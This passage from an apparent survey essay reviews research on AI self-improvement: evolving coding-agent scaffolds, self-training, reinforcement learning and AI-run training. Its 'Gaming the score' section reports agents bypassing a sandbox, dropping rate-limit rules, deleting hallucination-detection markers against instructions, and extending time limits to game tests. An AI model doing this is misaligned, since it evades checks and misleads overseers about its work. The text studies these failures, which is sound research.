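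A software engineer would recognise the changes. The agent gained the ability to view part of a file and to replace a single string instead of the whole file. It made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. It also began checking whether an attempted fix had changed anything besides the tests. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, which is the situation the archive was meant for.

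One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money appears to have gone to testing, since running a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

Each of three comparison runs removed one part of the design. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved. The second kept only the latest working version. The third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

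| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The run in which the original agent makes every change matters most for recursive self-improvement. It still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement needed no recursion. The other 11 points are the evidence that better agents made better changes. New agents were also more likely to keep the ability to edit code in the full system, where 51% did, than when the original agent made every change, where 32.5% did. This is more direct evidence of improved self-modification than a benchmark score, though it is modest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot,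 where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it is hard to know how much the comparison runs would vary.

Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the exercises, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but gains of about one point suggest that much of the improvement on Polyglot was specific to o3-mini.

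### Gaming the score

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that raise the score without improving the agent. One program in Zelikman and colleagues' experiments raised its score this way by accident. It returned its predictions in a list of a different shape from the one the scoring code was written for, and the code computed an "accuracy" of over 1,000%.

The seed improver also contained rules on how often it could call the language model. They found that when they didn't enforce these rules strictly, programs that ignored them did better and were therefore selected. Later versions often dropped the rules altogether for "simplification". In a separate test, they generated 10,000 changes to an improver with a sandbox that restricted what its code could do. About 0.42% of GPT-4's changes bypassed the sandbox, against 0.12% of GPT-3.5's, and a written warning did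 not reduce the rate. Comments in the code gave reasons such as efficiency. Limits can be broken without any intention to cheat, because selection favors programs that do better by breaking them, whatever led the model to write those programs.

A side experiment on hallucination with the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clearer case. Its agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool they hadn't run, such as a report that tests had passed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the system to reduce this fabricated output, which they detected using markers in the agents' logs. Some agents removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and the detector then found nothing wrong. Eurisko's heuristic that added its own name to other rules' discoveries had also exploited a record that the program being judged could edit.

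In the main experiment, o1 could also have passed on the answers, because it saw the benchmark's private tests when it diagnosed failures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the starting score on Polyglot, which it could not have done by memorising SWE-bench answers.

The obvious defence against tampering is to keep the test where the agent can't edit it. This works, but people then have to keep control of part of the loop, and it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

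### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at rewriting itself. But according to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the designers of an earlier system, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, observed that an agent's current score does not always match its potential for further improvement. They therefore judged each agent partly by how well its descendants performed.

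The assumption fails more obviously outside programming. For example, an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers won't necessarily get better at editing Python.

*Hyperagents* (2026) proposes a remedy called a hyperagent, a single editable program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent decides how to change the program. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. For instance, if its changes keep failing because it keeps no record of past attempts, it could add one and consult it next time. The version built on the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the archive and the branching search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains.

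This comes closer to seed AI than a system that only improves its coding tools, because the improvement procedure can itself be improved. It is also riskier, because a bad change to the meta agent affects every later change, while a bad change to a file viewer makes only that tool worse. *Gödel Agent* (2024), which describes an earlier agent with an editable improvement procedure, also raises the concern that a system may become so complex through its own changes that it can no longer understand itself well enough to keep improving, though nobody had then established at what point this happens.

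### Cheaper ways to judge a change

At $350 per test, the verifier was the bottleneck. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, reduced this cost by asking a language model to compare agents before testing them. Their system, SIFT, shows the judge the source code of a new agent and of an existing one and asks which is better. It does this against up to ten of the strongest agents so far, and turns the wins and losses into one strength θ per agent, using the formula

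P(i beats j) = θ(i) / (θ(i) + θ(j))

An agent with a strength of 3 should therefore win three-quarters of its comparisons against an agent with a strength of 1. SIFT uses the resulting ranking, together with test scores, to choose parents and decide which agents to test first. It can build on a promising agent while that agent's test is still running.

Each comparison costs about four cents, and a test on 50 Polyglot exercises costs about $6. Using Qwen3-30B, a small open model, to attempt the exercises, SIFT improved from 20% to 31.1% on the full benchmark in under seven hours, for $34. With o3-mini, it reached 35.1%, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The o3-mini version reached 29.8% without a judge.

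Fu and colleagues also found that the judge's assessment was sometimes more reliable than the test score. They ran SIFT on TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks, using 50 of them during the search. The highest-scoring agent solved 19 of the 50, up from 14 for the starting agent, but averaged 28.1% on the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge rated highest had solved only 18 of the 50 but averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. The judge had detected from the code that the highest scorer's main new feature was switched off by default. When scores are this noisy, choosing the top scorer from many agents largely selects for luck.

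In the strongest runs, the judge was a more capable model than the one doing the tasks, so SIFT doesn't show a weak system judging itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that a judge that keeps favouring familiar edits may suppress the unusual branches that an archive is meant to preserve. In SIFT, the model that proposed changes occasionally tried to game the test by allowing more time or more retries. Fu and colleagues blocked such changes by restricting which files the agents could edit.

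### Improvement without a score

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves its own code without using task scores. In each generation, ELITE reads its code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one into a separate copy of itself. It then reads the seven programs to work out which of their features would fit together, overlap or conflict, and writes a compatible selection into a single new version. That version replaces the current one if it passes some fixed checks, such as whether the program starts and can call its tools, but none of the checks measures whether it solves tasks better.

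The researchers measured that afterwards on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, and on subsets of two benchmarks that the search had not used. The two rival systems had used the 60 Pro tasks to guide their evolution. All the systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores are averages of three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
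| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The systems that used scores gained more than 26 points on the 60 tasks that had guided them and almost nothing on other tasks. The agents had adapted to those 60 tasks more than they had improved at programming, though nobody had tampered with a test. ELITE's improvements were more general, and it cost about $8 per run instead of $45 or $30.

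A system can probably improve without finding out whether its changes work because its language model was trained on a great deal of writing about good software, including agents, and can often recognise a sensible design. This source of information is limited, since it depends on what the model has already learned. The basic checks mattered too. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed them, the final score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, about where the agent had started.

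The gains also came early. In one ten-generation run that the researchers examined closely, the first accepted change took the agent from 60% to 81.7%. Four more accepted changes added five points in total, and the score fell twice along the way.

### Revising knowledge instead of code

Recursa, a system from Alibaba, revises a store of written instructions, skills and notes without changing the model or the control code. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Recursa*, 2026) tested it on legal research in the files of a fictional law firm. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion on a checklist.

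The system first reads the firm's files, writes a guide to them and practises on questions it made up. Then it attempts 150 training tasks, with several copies of the model working on different topics. Each copy looks for the cause of its failures and edits the store. It then repeats the failed tasks and some it had already passed, and keeps an edit only if the edit fixes a failure without causing a new one. The system then merges the copies' edits. In one case, the model had been searching for contracts with a "no-shop" clause, which bars a seller from seeking other buyers. After learning, it also looked for clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and found a more recent contract it had missed.

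On 100 held-out tasks, the share of passing answers rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. In each case the same model did the tasks and wrote the revisions, and no stronger model taught it. But a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max, graded the answers against the checklists, so the system did not have to judge the quality of its own answers. The 55% may also slightly overstate the improvement, because the version from the previous round did better on the training tasks but scored 48% on the held-out ones.

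The results were worse when a single learner worked through all the training tasks than when the tasks were divided up. With Qwen3.8-Flash, five rounds of revision lowered the score on those tasks from 37.3% to 30%. So the same model could improve or degrade its own knowledge store, depending on how the researchers organised the work.

### The ceiling set by frozen weights

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask whether a self-rewriting agent must level off if its weights never change. Their answer is what they call a stationarity dichotomy. Suppose V measures the quality of the agent's work, and each round of revision raises V by some expected amount.

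1. If V has a fixed ceiling B, the gains from all future rounds add up to at most B minus the starting quality. They must therefore shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.6 under a ceiling of 0.9 can make at most 30 gains of 0.01.
2. If the gains never fall below some fixed amount, V eventually passes any ceiling, so no fixed ceiling can exist.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions about what could move the ceiling. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can make, even with its weights frozen. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it in later rounds to find fixes that it previously had no way to check. The second is that the weights set a final ceiling that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

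Together these imply that an agent with frozen weights must level off eventually, but not necessarily soon or smoothly. It may level off, then start improving again after it builds a new tool, and stored knowledge might have the same effect. An agent that only retries with the same tools does not start improving again in this way. Only changing the model's weights or architecture can raise the final limit.

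Neither assumption has been proven, and the second doesn't specify how high the eventual limit is. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, but writing, instruments and institutions have greatly extended what people can do. A language model with frozen weights might likewise become much more capable with better tools and notes. But ELITE's gains leveled off quickly, which suggests that such a model might already be close to its limit.

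Running more copies does not necessarily help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents can't beat the best agent's ceiling, though it reaches that ceiling sooner. Voting can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. In their test, 30 agents from one family of models tended to fail together, and a majority failed 23 of 55 tasks. This weakens Hall's suggestion that many machines could take the place of a scientific community, at least if the machines are near-copies that only vote. It is weaker evidence about agents that build on one another's results.

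The same researchers also looked for the predicted levelling off. They gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software bugs, and the average gain per round shrank for both, from 0.156 to 0.029 for the stronger one. But the easy bugs got fixed first, which would produce a decline even without a ceiling. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit to the next, and 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern. The researchers proposed, but did not run, an experiment to find the cause. It would give a frozen model progressively better scaffolds, up to one that lets it write and keep its own tools, and check whether each scaffold lets the model solve tasks it could not solve before.

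If they are right about tools, a safety check that only detects changes to the weights will miss some improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a system that rewrites its scaffold between assessments could become more capable without triggering a new one.

### How weak the starting systems were

The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved only a fifth of its tasks because its scaffold was poor. Its language model was among the best available for programming at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with the original scaffold but solved almost 60% of the tasks with the improved one, so the model already had most of the ability it needed, and the original scaffold's crude editor had been limiting it. Much of the agent's improvement came from removing obstacles like this, and there are a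 limited number of them.

Other results that seem to involve weak systems usually also rely on a stronger one. In the SIFT run that reached 31.1% on Polyglot, a model with 30 billion parameters attempted the exercises, but one with 480 billion wrote the changes and judged them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improved the memory systems of ten models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters. Task success rose in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. A fixed procedure, which the agent cannot change, diagnoses each failure and revises the memory. The result shows that a weak model can benefit from a better scaffold, which is easier than designing one.

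ELITE is a better test because one model does everything. With the weaker Qwen-3.7-Plus, it raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 33.3% to 45.6%, less than half the gain it made with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So a model that fails two-thirds of the tasks can still make useful changes to itself. Models now evidently reach this level of ability easily, though in 2023 GPT-3.5 usually made its own scaffold worse.

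A system still seems to need to start out more capable if it has to run more of the improvement loop itself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This approach beat procedures that people had designed in advance when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was medium-strength.

None of these systems went from weak to strong at research, nor were they designed to. They improved at tasks that people had chosen, and their scores mostly stayed well below perfect. An agent that has used up the easy improvements to its scaffold would have to improve the model inside it, which requires something to train on.

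## Models that train on their own output

A language model can supply its own training data. It generates many answers, a filter selects the better ones, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The improved model then generates the next batch. Changing the weights is slower than editing a scaffold, as Ren and colleagues note, but the gains are more stable and carry over to more tasks.

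The model could already produce the answers it trains on. Any new information comes from how a verifier selects among them, so the results depend heavily on the verifier.

### AlphaZero

The clearest climb from no skill to superhuman skill is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave it the rules but no human games, and it began by playing at random. Training repeated four steps:

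1. A neural network takes a position and assigns each legal move a probability. It also estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses those numbers to explore 800 possible continuations. Because it looks ahead, the move it settles on is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. AlphaZero plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the choices the search made, and its estimate towards the actual result. The next search therefore starts from better guesses.

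AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 1,000 games, the finished version won 155 and lost six.

This worked because board games have fixed rules, so a program can simulate any move exactly without consulting the outside world. Games also require only computing time, so AlphaZero could play tens of millions of them. Each game ends in an exact result that the program cannot fake. In self-play, the opponent is also always equally strong. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little about which moves were good.

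With a verifier like this, a model needs almost no initial ability to start learning. But this was not recursive self-improvement, because the human-written training procedure stayed the same.

A language model can't start from random play, because random text would practically never solve a maths problem and the model would have no successes to learn from. A Go player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from, while a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) thousands of times in a row. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training on human writing gives the model reasonable answers to start from, but anything far from those answers is likely to be nonsense, so the model rarely explores beyond them.

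### A worked example

Suppose a language model attempts 1,000 maths questions and gets 300 right. What it learns from depends on which answers the verifier keeps.

| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of training set that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Right 80% of the time | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Without a verifier, the training set is only as accurate as the model, so there is no reason to expect training on it to help. The imperfect verifier keeps four-fifths of the right answers and one-fifth of the wrong ones, which quadruples the ratio of right to wrong. If the retrained model is as accurate as its training set, and the verifier's mistakes are random, the next two rounds raise the model's accuracy to 87% and then 96%.

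In practice, mistakes are rarely random. Suppose all 140 of the wrong answers that got through contain the same error, such as a forgotten unit conversion, which the verifier can't detect. In the second round, the verifier accepts every wrong answer with this error while still rejecting a fifth of the right ones. Training on the accepted answers therefore teaches the model to repeat the error, and its accuracy falls from 63% to 58%, then to 52%, and to below half by the fourth round.

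This is a particular danger when a model checks its own work, because it will tend to approve the same false claims it tends to write. A verifier that makes more mistakes, but different ones, could be more useful.

### The generation-verification gap

Whether a model can improve by judging its own answers depends on whether it is better at judging than at answering. Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), measure this with the generation-verification gap. The model answers a set of questions, scores its own answers, and discards or downweights those with low scores. The gap is the average quality of what remains minus the average quality of everything:

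gap = quality of selected answers − quality of all answers

In the worked example, the 80% verifier produces a gap of 33 points. A model that accepts answers at random has a gap of zero, and one that accepts its wrong answers more often than its right ones has a negative gap. A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so the relative gap divides the gap by the distance to a perfect score. In the worked example, the relative gap is 33 out of 70, or 47%.

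The smallest models tested had no useful gap. They could answer some of the questions, but they couldn't tell which of their answers were right, so they had nothing to train on. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training. It also depended on the task. On trivia it was close to zero for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't remember who won a battle can't check the answer either. Only the largest models could improve at Sudoku. Checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, but the smaller models couldn't do even that.

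These results support the idea of a starting threshold. A model that judges itself must be large enough, and well enough trained, to have a gap on the task. The results also give some support to Chalmers's idea that more capable systems are better at making improvements, though here people made the models more capable through more pre-training. When Song and colleagues let models train on their own selections, the gains stopped after two or three rounds, as would be expected if the judge stays the same. Once a model mostly produces the answers it would have selected, further selection changes little.

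Models of similar size can perform very differently after the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues gave the same training to two models of about 3 billion parameters, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama levelled off at about 30%.

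The difference came from what the models already did before training. Qwen sometimes checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target. Llama rarely did, so training had few examples of these habits to reward. When Gandhi and colleagues showed Llama some solutions containing these habits before training, it improved about as much as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked equally well if they contained the habits. So a model that seems unable to improve itself may be missing something quite small, but in this experiment people and a stronger model supplied it.

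### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning is the form of this loop that developers now use most for reasoning. It makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, instead of merely discarding the wrong ones. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Each attempt's effect on the weights depends on its advantage:

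advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6.

Scores on maths and programming tests rise a great deal after such training. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about what this means, because the same score can reflect different abilities. A model that is right 30% of the time might have a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, or it might always solve 30% of the problems and never solve the rest. With ten attempts per problem, the first model would solve about 97% of the problems at least once, and the second would still solve 30%. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k roughly measures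 what the model can do at all.

Yue and colleagues tracked both while they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on competition maths.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
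| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became about four times as reliable on the problems it trained on, but the number of problems it could solve at all fell slightly. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard school competition problems, a similarly trained model solved 19 at least once in a very large number of attempts. The original model solved those 19 and four others. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar, although in a sample of programming problems the trained model solved one that the original did not.

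The original model probably didn't succeed by guessing, even though 256 attempts gave it many chances to. Yue and colleagues checked its correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. They conclude that reinforcement learning brings out what a model can already do. By contrast, a model that trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than before.

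Other experiments also suggest that much of the ability is present before training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem improved maths scores considerably, though one problem teaches almost no mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, and longer training produced a smaller but real gain in reasoning.

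In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write solutions to AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the untrained model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The untrained model could evidently write most of each solution by itself, but it couldn't reliably make the crucial choices, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" did not replace the trained model's choices.

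The main evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The model gained about 15 percentage points on maths and 55 on logic puzzles. It also solved some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it made. It improved most where the original was weakest. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon and used kinds of problem that the models already knew well.

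### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Both sides can be right about different problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models whose entire training they controlled. They pre-trained a model on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths.

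On problems of the familiar length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128, and the improvement extended to problems of up to 20 operations. The benefit disappeared when the training problems were far too hard. The model could learn to solve hard problems in a certain context if problems set in that context had made up 1% of its pre-training data, but not if they had made up 0.1% or less.

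Very hard problems don't help, because if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the weights don't change. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this with a small amount of outside help. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

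At the edge of its ability, a model seems mostly to get better at using methods it has already learned. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, by working backwards from the result, or by using either method at random. Reinforcement learning then raised the score on harder puzzles above 95% for the model taught both methods, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% and did not invent the other.

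Models can learn to combine skills if they practise combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned two maths skills separately and usually failed at problems that required both. They also scored near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. But in *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on problems with two linked parts improved accuracy on problems with three, from 58% to 78% for the largest model. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) also found that models trained on Countdown reused solutions to small sub-puzzles in larger puzzles of shapes they hadn't seen.

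The dispute has largely been settled, at least for small models. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and it extends the model's ability when the problems are slightly too hard for it. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and far less training than the leading developers can afford, so they don't show how far the largest training runs can extend a model's ability.

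Gains in reliability also matter. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the same task 82% of the time. An improvement like this can make a useless agent useful. It can also bring problems that were hopeless in one round within the model's reach, so that they can provide training in the next. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest reselecting problems as a model improves. Someone or something then has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty, with a means of checking the answers.

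### Models that set their own problems

A model can try to supply the problems as well. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model invent small programming puzzles and solve them. A puzzle might give a program and an input and ask for the output, or give the program and the output and ask for a suitable input. Running the program checks the answer, so the verifier is exact. If the model solves a share s of its attempts at a puzzle, the reward for inventing it is:

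reward = 1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 if every attempt fails

The model gets no reward for setting a problem it solves on every attempt and the highest reward for one it rarely solves, so it learns to set itself problems near the edge of its ability. The method used no human-written problems and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on standard maths and programming tests by about 10 points. The gain was smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model and larger for a 14-billion-parameter model.

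Absolute Zero is probably the closest counterpart to AlphaZero among language models. A computer that runs programs takes the place of the rules of chess. In chess, an opponent keeps the game focused on winning, but programming has no equivalent of checkmate. The reward only requires puzzles to be difficult, so a model could keep earning it forever with pointless puzzles about obscure text manipulation.

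R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on maths questions without an exact verifier. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes the questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when about half the solver's answers agree with the most common one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 6.5 points on maths tests over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first round.

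Huang and colleagues found that as R-Zero's questions got harder, the share of the answers it treated as correct that were actually correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. This decline is hard to avoid because R-Zero favours questions on which the solver's answers are divided, and a vote among those answers is then least reliable. If 30% of the answers are right and 40% share the same mistake, the mistake wins the vote and training rewards it. A model that trains on its own questions therefore tends to stop improving when it can no longer check its answers reliably, even if it can still produce harder questions.

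### Model collapse

If a model trains on its own output without any selection, it can get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, an early generation still wrote about architecture, but the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

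The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none mentions it, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn about the disease. Later models trained on its output can't recover the missing information. Sampling also reduces the spread of numerical data. If each generation estimates a bell curve from 100 values drawn from the previous generation's curve, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, and after 100 generations it is only 37% of the original. Errors in the models add to the damage, because each generation learns its predecessor's mistakes.

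Shumailov and colleagues discarded most or all of the original text after the first generation, which developers don't need to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they calculated that the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error if new data replace the old, but never more than π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error if the data accumulate. In their experiments with models of language, molecular structures and images, performance also declined when they replaced the data and stayed roughly stable when they accumulated it.

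Model collapse is therefore a weak argument against self-improvement. A developer can prevent it by keeping the real data, and a good verifier removes many of the errors that would otherwise build up. But keeping the data only stops the model from getting worse. Selection can also cause a milder loss of the same kind, because it favours common successes over rare ones. The fall in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues measured looks like an example of this, with the model losing some unusual solutions as it became more reliable overall.

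### An AI that runs the training

In all these experiments, people designed the training. A system that improved itself unaided would also have to choose the data and settings, start the runs and interpret the results. A-Evolve-Training, whose modest gains count against Bentley's objection, does this for a model with 30 billion parameters. Shi, He and colleagues (2026) entered the system in a public contest to improve an Nvidia model's performance on logic puzzles.

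In each round, eight AI agents start from the same training program, which people wrote and checked. One leaves it unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance. Each of the others tries a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of data, and launches its own training run. Another agent summarises the results, and a different one rewrites the instructions for the next round. The system scores its models on an internal test and also receives their scores from the contest's public leaderboard.

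| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87 at the time, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000. Shi and colleagues are more interested in the third round. The agents had found that the model was weakest at puzzles about equations and had trained it on more of them, which raised the internal score to a record but barely changed the leaderboard score. The system then flagged its internal test as misleading and set the fourth round to try changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

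Human researchers make the same correction when a test stops being informative, and it is impressive that the system made it without help. But it needed the second score that the contest organisers provided. On the internal test alone, round three would have looked like a breakthrough. The system also checked the leaderboard in every round, so part of the last small gain may be due to luck or adaptation to the leaderboard's test. Shi and colleagues have run the campaign only once.

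The agents that ran the experiments did not get better, so this isn't yet recursive self-improvement. Every round also restarted from the human-written program. Shi and colleagues had tried letting specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, and found that unnoticed variations piled up until they could no longer tell which changes had helped.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes another system that automates training. It beat earlier systems on four small models, averaging 49.5% against 40.2% on one of them. Its agent ran on a newer language model than its closest rival's did, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the method rather than the newer model. If better language models make better trainers, the process could become recursive once a system trains the model it runs on.

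### A model that trains itself as a team

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, come closer to closing that loop. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, for every role, on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy that have no simple right answer. Each cycle has two stages:

1. The model writes a plan for dividing a task among several copies of itself, and the copies carry it out. The model compares the result with its best earlier result, keeps the better plan and writes a revised one.
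2. The copies carry out the best plan for each task 18 times. The model ranks the results in a tournament, and training uses the records of the top 15. The plan itself is left out of the training text, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being told how.

Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the trained model's work with the original's on three tasks kept out of training. They rated the trained model's work higher in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model's score rose from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, a public test of scientific data analysis, but did not improve on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks.

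For recursive self-improvement, it matters more whether the model became better at improving itself. Training left it better equipped for the next cycle in two ways. Its judgements of finished work agreed with those of the outside models 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although it was not trained to judge. It also wrote better plans. When the original model followed the once-trained model's plans, the results beat those from its own plans in 64% of comparisons.

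The loop had outside help, since GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks and people designed the two stages. Much of what the model learned was also a single habit, handing work to another copy of itself. The original model did this in one of 110 test runs, and the twice-trained model did it in 87. Learning such a habit can produce a large gain once, as learning the missing habits did for Llama, but later cycles may not produce another as large. Two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would continue, especially since self-judged training in *Mind the Gap* stopped producing gains after two or three.

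Lee and colleagues also tested how much the model's own weakness held it back. They had GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, revise and judge the plans, while the original Qwen model carried them out. Successful plans appeared considerably sooner. But Qwen's weakness mostly just slowed the search on these tasks, because even when it did everything itself, it found a plan that beat working without one in every outside judgement on 11 of the 12 tasks, within 20 attempts at each.

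## Whether the gains compound

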